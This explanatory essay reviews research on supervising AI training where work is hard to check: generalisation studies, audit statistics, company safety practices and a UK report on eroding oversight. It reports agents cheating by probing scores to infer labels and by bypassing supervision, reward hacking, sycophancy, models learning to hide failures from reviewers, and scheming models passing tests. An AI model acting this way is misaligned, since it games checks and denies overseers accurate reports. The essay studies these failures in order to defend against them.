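The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct labels. On the coding problems, agents ran the programs, which made both the weak supervisor and the strong model unnecessary. Being skilled enough to beat the researchers at the task did not make these agents respect its purpose. The researchers could catch the cheating because they had the correct labels, which nobody would have for a task beyond human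 judgement.

A follow-up came closer to testing honesty. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models. The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each behaviour. On the tests whose scores they were trying to raise, the best methods closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score for deception, 39% for concealing uncertainty and 26% for sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For all ten behaviours, the best method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

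This is good evidence that training against dishonesty on some tests can reduce it on others. But a program or an AI judge could score all the tests, so the study doesn't show whether a model would be equally honest about work that nobody can score. The agents' methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but each idea was tried only once, while the agents could revise their methods many times.

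### From easy problems to hard ones

Another way to study generalisation is to train a model on easy problems and test it on hard ones. Early results were encouraging. In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy problems did almost as well on a hard test as models trained on hard problems. The same year, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues found that reward models could generalise from easy problems to hard ones even when models trained to produce the answers did not.

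Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used a finer measure. They took the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks and estimated how hard each question was from which models got it right:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a model whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. The researchers sorted each benchmark's questions into ten difficulty levels, trained a model on one level and tested it on the other nine. The gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank with distance. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, training on the easiest tenth helped with other easy questions, but the benefit quickly faded in the harder half. Some models ended up less accurate than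 before training.

The training method probably explains part of this. Kordi and colleagues had their models imitate correct answers, which seems to generalise worse than learning from scored attempts. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), every method tested except plain imitation improved performance on problems harder than those in training, and reinforcement learning did best. But the gains almost vanished when the same procedure appeared in a different form. In *MetaLint* (2025), imitation training on easily checked coding rules made one model worse at applying harder rules, and the skill carried over only after a later stage of training on preferences.

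Kordi and colleagues also found that what people consider hard often differs from what is hard for models. On one set of mathematics problems, the number of steps in the solution had almost no correlation (−0.08) with difficulty for models. The researchers argue that earlier studies exaggerated generalisation because their "hard" problems included many that are easy for models. That criticism is fair if the aim is to learn how well a model generalises to problems that are harder for it. For supervision, human difficulty is the more useful measure, because people can supply good labels for problems they find easy. If some of the problems people can't solve are easy for the model, training on human-easy problems could generalise further than the newer results suggest.

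Neither measure is quite right, because a problem can be hard to solve but easy to check. All of these benchmarks have known correct answers, so they provide little evidence about tasks for which nobody can write an answer key.

### From mathematics and code to open-ended work

Training a model on some tasks can also improve its results on similar ones. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), training an already strong coding model on 1,700 automatically scored tasks raised its results on six other coding benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. The largest gain came on a benchmark of 20 tasks, where the model solved five instead of one. All the habits that changed were ones the training had rewarded.

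*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) is the most direct test of transfer to open-ended work. Yin, Fu and colleagues trained copies of a small model that had never been trained to chat, varying the kind of question and the kind of reward. The table gives each version's accuracy on mathematics and its scores on two chat benchmarks, where an AI judge compares its answers with another model's. The version trained on 230,000 questions came from another team.

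| Training | Mathematics | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| 5,000 mathematics problems, scored against a key | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| 5,000 questions from many subjects, scored against a key | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| 230,000 questions from many subjects, scored against a key | 77.0 | 30.3 | 65.0 |
| 5,000 chat requests, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

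Training on mathematics alone made the model much better at chat. With the last row as the ceiling, training on mathematics achieved 45% of the possible gain on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. But using 46 times as many questions with answer keys did not close the rest of the gap. The difference remained when the scoring discounted length and formatting, so longer answers don't fully explain it.

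The experiment shows that skill partly carries over from checkable tasks to open-ended ones, but direct training works better where it is possible. Since the model started with no chat training, some of its improvement may have come from just learning to give a complete answer. And because a reward model can score chat reasonably well, the experiment can't show how much skill carries over to work that neither people nor reward models can score.

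### Why review may not catch what is left

Bowkis and colleagues examine the case where this matters most to them. In it, AI agents do much of the research on making the next, more capable model safe. People then combine the results to estimate the chance that the new model is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden goal. The paper assumes that the agents are not trying to sabotage anything, but argues that the estimate could still be badly wrong.

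One reason is that training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the others. Suppose a body of research contains 100 plain mistakes and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the plain ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Training on the reviewers' verdicts then teaches the agents to avoid most of the plain mistakes:

| | Plain mistakes made | Subtle mistakes made | Share caught in review | Mistakes left |
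|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 55% | 90 |
| After training | 10 | 100 | 26% | 81 |

The agents make almost half as many mistakes, but reviewers miss almost as many as before, and all but one of the missed mistakes are subtle. A reviewer who remembers finding more errors would think the research had improved far more than it has. The agents may also make errors unlike those humans make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

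Training agents on tasks that are easier to score, and relying on generalisation, is meant to avoid this. The paper's example of a task that is hard to score is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. An easier substitute is predicting the results of existing honesty tests, because a program can mark the predictions. An agent that predicts well may have learned what makes models honest, or only what makes them pass those tests. To find out, researchers would have to score the new experiments it designs, and if they could do that reliably, they would hardly need the substitute. The alternatives are a theory good enough to predict what carries over to the real task, or a better way of judging that task, such as debate or task splitting, which researchers have tried as aids to human judgement.

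Combining the studies creates a further problem, even if each one is sound. Suppose people start with even odds that a model is scheming, and it passes ten tests. An honest model passes each test 90% of the time. A scheming model passes each test 30% of the time if a theory of how models behave is right, but 90% of the time if the theory is wrong. The theory has a 10% chance of being wrong.

| Evidence | Chance that the model is scheming |
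|---|---|
| One test passed | 29% |
| Ten passed, treated as independent | 0.01% |
| Ten passed, all relying on the same theory | 9% |

Even if each study reports its own uncertainty correctly, the person who combines them can be wrong by a factor of almost 900. Another 90 tests based on the same theory would leave the answer at 9%. The shared assumption is easy to see in this example, but AI agents with the same training may share other assumptions that nobody has noticed. People could ask an agent to pick a few decisive studies, but then they would have to trust its choice.

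### Amodei's case for broader training

Bowkis and colleagues contrast their argument with a view they attribute to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that training on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will generalise to the rest. Amodei explains this view in Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He compares current training with the early history of language models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly, but GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and gained abilities nobody had trained for. For example, it could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. Amodei expects similar generalisation as reinforcement learning spreads from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, and says he already sees substantial generalisation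 to unverifiable tasks. He is still unsure about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel.

Bowkis and colleagues reply that good writing is poor evidence of generalisation, since developers can train on people's judgements of it. Yin and colleagues' results weaken this reply, since training on mathematics alone improved chat. Their results also give Amodei only limited support, because training on far more questions from many subjects brought no further improvement. But a small model trained mostly on science questions is a weak test of his prediction, which is about much larger models and a much wider range of tasks.

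Amodei has the better evidence about skill. His historical example is real, and several experiments have found at least partial transfer. But he offers no measurements from tasks that nobody can check, and the expert reviewers who rejected AI agents' open-ended research papers in 2026 found that skills had not yet transferred well enough to that kind of work. Bowkis and colleagues don't show that generalisation fails, since their evidence is mostly the history of science and examples of models cheating on hard tasks. But their argument about stand-ins holds even if Amodei is right, because a model could become excellent at uncheckable work without anyone being able to confirm it. It could also become skilled without becoming careful, and Amodei's example gives no evidence about whether that would happen.

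### Two ways to test generalisation

Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds of task that are hard to supervise in practice but have answers researchers can look up.

One kind of experiment uses tasks that experts can judge but novices can't. Novices supervise the training, and experts score the result. For example, researchers could train one copy of a model on novices' ratings and another only on related problems with answer keys, then ask experts which copy does better work and which is more open about its mistakes. This extends the sandwiching experiments from helping people judge to training models. Like those experiments, it works only where experts are reliable.

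The other uses research that was settled after the model's training data ends, so the model can't have read the answer. Researchers compare several stand-in tasks by how well each prepares the model to judge such questions. They could also give agents the notes and code from a half-finished project and see whether the agents continue it as successfully as people did. More research has been settled since older models' training data ended, but those models are weaker, so researchers would have to assume that what works for them also works for newer models.

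*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this second test. It gives AI agents the background to 152 papers from a leading machine-learning conference and compares the agents' decisions with those of the human authors. Because this measures similarity to people, an agent that chose a better experiment than the authors did would lose marks. To test judgement, researchers would need to score each decision by what later work found.

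## Choosing where to train on human judgement

Developers have to decide how to train their models before anyone has run these experiments. They can decide separately for each task, because the same model may write code that they can score with tests today and forecasts that nobody can score until 2036.

### What to measure first

The choice of where to train on human judgement depends on how often the check accepts bad work, what each check costs, how long it takes, how much harm an undetected error does, and whether later events would correct the error.

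A developer has to measure the false acceptance rate, f, on the model's own outputs. The developer could draw 200 of them at random and have specialists judge them slowly. If the specialists find 60 bad outputs and the ordinary raters had accepted 18 of those, f is 30%. With only 60 bad outputs, the true rate could be from about 20% to 43%. The developer also has to repeat the measurement during training, because training changes which errors the model makes.

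Cost matters partly because it affects how carefully people check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI work could overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does, and that approving work without understanding it is meaningless. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. If a developer measures f when raters have half an hour per piece but gives raters only three minutes during training, the measured rate no longer applies.

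For work that people will use, harm and later correction fit into one formula:

expected harm per accepted piece = share of accepted work that is bad × chance that nobody corrects the error in time × harm from an uncorrected error

Suppose 10% of accepted work is bad and an uncorrected error costs £1,000. If users catch four in five coding errors in time, the expected harm is £20 per piece. If readers catch only one in ten factual errors, the expected harm is £90 per piece. An extra review that costs £50 per piece can't pay for itself on code, but it can on factual work if it catches more than 56% of the errors.

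When human judges accept an error during training, the model learns to make more errors like it. The paper on comprehension audits notes that flaws which spread into a trained model may be impossible to detect, and are expensive to fix because the developer has to retrain the model.

### Six options

With these measurements, a developer can go down this list and stop at the first option that fits:

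1. Score the task automatically, if a program can test what people want and lets little bad work through.
2. Train on human ratings, if people can judge the work quickly and miss little, or if their preference is most of what matters.
3. Train on assisted ratings, if people miss too much alone and experiments show that the assistance lowers f on this kind of work.
4. Train on an easier related task, if verdicts on the real task cost too much or come too late, and there is evidence that the skill carries over.
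5. Train lightly on ratings and stop early, if the ratings follow quality at first but the model could learn to exploit them.
6. Leave the task out of training and limit the model's use there, if every other option is too risky for the harm at stake.

Developers can use unassisted human ratings for titles or the tone of a reply, and AI-assisted ratings for court filings, where an AI assistant roughly halved reviewers' errors. They can also combine options, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it trained its R1 model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that lasted 1,700 steps. Fixed rules scored the mathematics, code and logic. The team added rewards from models of human preference only for the last 400 steps, because it found that more training on them could lead to reward hacking. For tasks with no reliable score, the team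 had the model imitate examples that people had helped to produce, and used reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

Even this short period of preference training seems to have had a large effect. During the final stage, R1's score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its mathematics scores rose by less than two points. But AlpacaEval's AI judge may share the reward model's preferences, so the answers may have improved less than the score did.

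DeepSeek also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering. Tests can score that work accurately enough, but they took so long to run that they slowed training down.

### Four tasks worked through

The table applies the five inputs to four tasks. An asterisk marks a number invented for illustration. The other figures for the factual report come from the experiment in which specialists checked AI-written research reports.

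| | Small code fix | Formal proof | Ten-year forecast | Long factual report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Test suite | Lean | The event itself | Specialist who opens the sources |
| False acceptance rate | 30%* | Near zero, if the statement is right | Near zero after ten years, unknown before | 28% to 47% |
| Cost per check | A minute of computing* | Minutes of computing | Almost nothing | 25 minutes per claim |
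| Delay | A minute* | Minutes | Ten years | Two working weeks for 200 claims |
| Harm from an undetected error | £500* | £5,000* | £10 million* | £20,000* |
| Would later events correct it? | Usually, when users report the bug | Often, when experts study the result | Only after people have acted on it | Rarely |
| **Deciding input** | Later correction | False acceptance rate | Delay | Cost per check |
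| **Choice** | Score with tests | Score with Lean | Train on shorter-range questions and limit use | Train on assisted ratings of random claims |

A false acceptance rate of 30% is high but tolerable for a small code fix. If 80% of the model's fixes are good and the tests pass 90% of those, about 8% of accepted fixes are bad. If users catch four in five of these in time, the expected harm is about £8 per fix. Each bug report also gives the developer a new test, which improves the check. For a fix to a login system, a security specialist should also rate the work, because an attacker might find the hole before any user reports it.

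Lean checks proofs with a near-zero error rate, so a developer can train hard against it as long as people set the statement in advance. If the model can write its own statement and definitions, it could earn reward by making the theorem easier to prove than intended, as in the faulty version of the twin prime conjecture. The near-zero error rate would then cover only part of the check, because Lean does not test whether the statement means what people intended.

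The ten-year forecast will be easy to check accurately once the ten years are up, but developers can't wait that long to train the model. The obvious substitute is to train on questions that resolve within three months, since a developer could complete 40 rounds of such training in ten years, but nobody knows how well skill at these questions carries over to ten-year ones. People will also act on the forecast long before they can check it, so the developer should discourage them from making an irreversible decision based on the forecast alone. These measures would be unnecessary for a forecast of next quarter's sales, because developers could train on the outcome.

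For factual reports, checking a random sample of claims is better than checking them all because it takes far less time. Checking 1,000 reports of 200 claims each would take more than 83,000 hours, while checking ten random claims from each would take about 4,200. A report with a tenth of its claims wrong would score 90% on average either way. Because the claims are chosen at random, training doesn't reward the model for putting its errors in less conspicuous ones. A sample of ten makes each score noisy, but random noise mostly averages out in training.

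The raters' own errors don't average out so easily, so they need help, such as the AI checker's evidence that made the specialists more accurate. The developer also needs a separate rating for coverage, because otherwise the model could score well by making a few safe claims and leaving out everything difficult. If the claims were all figures copied from one database, a program could check every one without sampling.

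### Noticing that training has gone too far

The clearest warning comes when ratings keep rising but a slower, better audit finds no matching improvement. In this invented example, raters accept 90% of good work throughout:

| Training steps | Work the raters accept | Work that is good, by the audit | False acceptance rate | Accepted work that is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 60% | 30% | 82% |
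| 200 | 72% | 70% | 30% | 88% |
| 400 | 79% | 72% | 50% | 82% |
| 600 | 87% | 70% | 80% | 72% |

The audit shows that quality almost stopped rising after step 200, and that most of the later gain in approval came from raters approving bad work. Someone who saw only the raters' verdicts would keep the version from step 600. The version from step 400 produced slightly more good work than the one from step 200, but the step 200 version is the better choice for anyone who relies on the same raters to screen the finished model's work.

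Some signs that training has gone too far take less effort to monitor. Answers may grow longer or gain citations, though auditors find them no better. Most answers may start to open with the same phrase, or raters may approve more of the errors the developer planted. None of these proves that training has gone too far, but each is a good reason to hold the next audit sooner.

### How large an audit to run

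If a share q of accepted work is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen accepted pieces contain no bad ones is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If 5% of accepted work were bad, a random sample of 59 accepted pieces would contain no bad ones only 4.8% of the time. So if auditors examine such a sample and find no errors, the developer can say with 95% confidence that less than 5% of accepted work is bad. Supporting the 5% limit after finding one error takes 93 pieces in total, with no second error. Supporting a 1% limit takes 299 pieces with no errors.

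An audit of 59 pieces is a harsh test of a good model, because the auditors will find at least one error about 45% of the time even when only 1% of accepted work is bad. The sample is also too small to show gradual decline. A developer would need about 140 pieces from each of two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% bad to 15% bad.

These numbers hold only if auditors recognise every bad piece. If they miss half at random, they need to check 119 pieces instead of 59 to establish the 5% limit. If they never notice a certain kind of error, no sample is large enough to reveal it. The time required also depends on what counts as a piece. Checking 59 claims from long reports takes about 25 hours, but checking every claim in 59 reports would take almost 5,000. Auditors should draw the claims from many reports, because errors within one report often have the same cause.

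A clean audit also doesn't show that the check is good. By the formula for accepted work, if a check accepts 30% of bad work and the model is right 90% of the time, less than 4% of the accepted work will be bad. If people then give the model harder tasks and it gets only half of them right, that share rises to a quarter. A developer should therefore audit again whenever the tasks change.

### Keeping the audit out of training

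If a developer rewards the model for passing the audit, the model can learn to exploit the auditors' mistakes just as it exploited the raters'. The developer then has no independent way to detect this.

The same problem can arise without any such reward. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and audits 59 accepted outputs from each. If 5% of each version's accepted outputs are bad, the chance that at least one version passes with no errors is about 63%. A developer who keeps adjusting the training until an audit comes out clean is likely to choose a version that passed by luck. The developer can use audits to decide when to stop, but should run the last one on new outputs, and only after choosing the version to keep.

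### What AI companies say they do

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists changes the company promised after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI called the release the wrong decision and committed to blocking future releases if testers' impressions pointed to problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an opt-in trial phase for users. Letting slower judgement override quick ratings is sensible, but these changes mostly apply after training has finished.

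By September 2026, OpenAI was asking for evidence earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration and its guidelines initial. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described containing models in isolated environments during research, then testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when staff use them. Both steps limit what a model can do while people are still unsure of it.

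Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the company checked a representative sample of its later-stage training data and rewards against Claude's constitution, the document that describes how it wants Claude to behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later run on another sample of training data also flagged nothing.

Dropping a check that duplicates others is reasonable, but the result is weak evidence that the rewards were sound. Anthropic was looking for egregious conflicts that Claude itself could detect, and a reward that slightly favours convincing mistakes would not be one of those. The company also did not give the sample size in its update, so nobody can work out how rare a problem would have to be for the check to miss it.

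Another possible audit is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way, because models that start out better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down, and reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures.

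### The UK AI Security Institute's report

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, published *Loss of Oversight*, a broader study of the same problem. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on the research literature and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, NGOs and universities. They concluded that the foundations of oversight are likely to erode unless developers act, and that newer methods are not yet mature enough to make up for the loss.

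They use "oversight" to mean auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. Taylor notes that this is a weaker aim than scalable oversight, which would have to be robust enough to train superhuman systems. The study is therefore more relevant to a developer's audits than to the ratings used in training.

UK AISI's summary *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that existing methods largely work well on today's systems because models reason in readable text, have limited ability to game tests and represent information internally in ways people can interpret. The study identifies more than 20 ways in which such advantages could disappear. In a personal comment, Taylor describes current oversight as "pretty decent" and says that people can usually catch an AI that deliberately does something bad. He makes a possible exception for "slop", meaning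 careless, low-quality work. Raters are also likely to miss slop in a long report.

The experts disagreed about several questions that affect how to train:

- Some systems could come to reason entirely in their internal state instead of in text. Experts disagreed about whether such designs will take over. If they do, auditors will lose one of their best sources of evidence.
- They also disagreed about whether monitoring a model's actions, and blocking or reversing suspicious ones, will be enough to prevent harm. The more effective this is, the safer it is to leave a task out of training and restrict the model's use there.
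- Developers sometimes stage situations that tempt a model to misbehave, called honeypots. Experts differed on whether the results are meaningful, and so on how much a clean result should count towards a release.
- Developers can train models to be honest or to make their reasoning more transparent. Experts disagreed about whether this good conduct would carry over to real use, which is the same uncertainty that surrounds training on easier tasks.

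Taylor and his co-authors recommend that developers keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, for the same reason that audits should be kept out of training. They add that these sources should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as those used in training. For example, two audits that both depend on the model's written reasoning could fail at the same time.

The institute has since tracked these properties while testing new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported that many of them were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A developer who relies on one of these sources for audits should therefore test how much it still reveals in each new model.

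### Using a model on tasks left out of training

The main objection to leaving hard-to-check tasks out of training is that people will still use the model for them, for example by asking for a ten-year forecast or a research plan. If training never covers such requests, it doesn't directly encourage the model to handle them carefully, and there is little evidence that good conduct carries over from other tasks.

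But training on a poor check can make accepted work less reliable. Suppose a model succeeds at a hard task 20% of the time, and reviewers accept 90% of good work and 30% of bad work. Out of 100 attempts, they accept 18 good pieces and 24 bad ones. Now suppose training on their approval raises the success rate to 30% but also teaches the model to hide its failures, so that reviewers accept 70% of bad work. They then accept 27 good pieces and 49 bad ones. The model is better at the task, but the share of accepted work that is good has fallen from 43% to 36%.

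A developer can also train some of the model's conduct on a task without rating the whole result. Raters can't tell whether a ten-year forecast is right, but they can check whether the model stated its assumptions, and a program can check whether its probabilities add up. For a research plan, raters can check whether the model admitted that it couldn't find some of the data. This training still needs to be light and audited, because a model could learn to recite caveats unrelated to its real uncertainty.

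Restricting use, the last option on the list, is harder than it sounds. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add warnings or refuse certain requests, but one that publishes the model for others to run has little control over how they use it. Monitoring after release can help. In a March 2026 report, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology considers it necessary for tracking unforeseen outputs, but describes best practices and validated methods as being at an early stage (NIST, 2026). For a ten-year forecast, monitoring would reveal few mistakes until long after people had acted on the forecast.

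The objection is therefore strongest for general-purpose models that anyone can use. The developer of such a model should train lightly on the parts of the task that people can judge. Training hard on overall approval would still be a mistake, because it rewards the model for hiding its failures.
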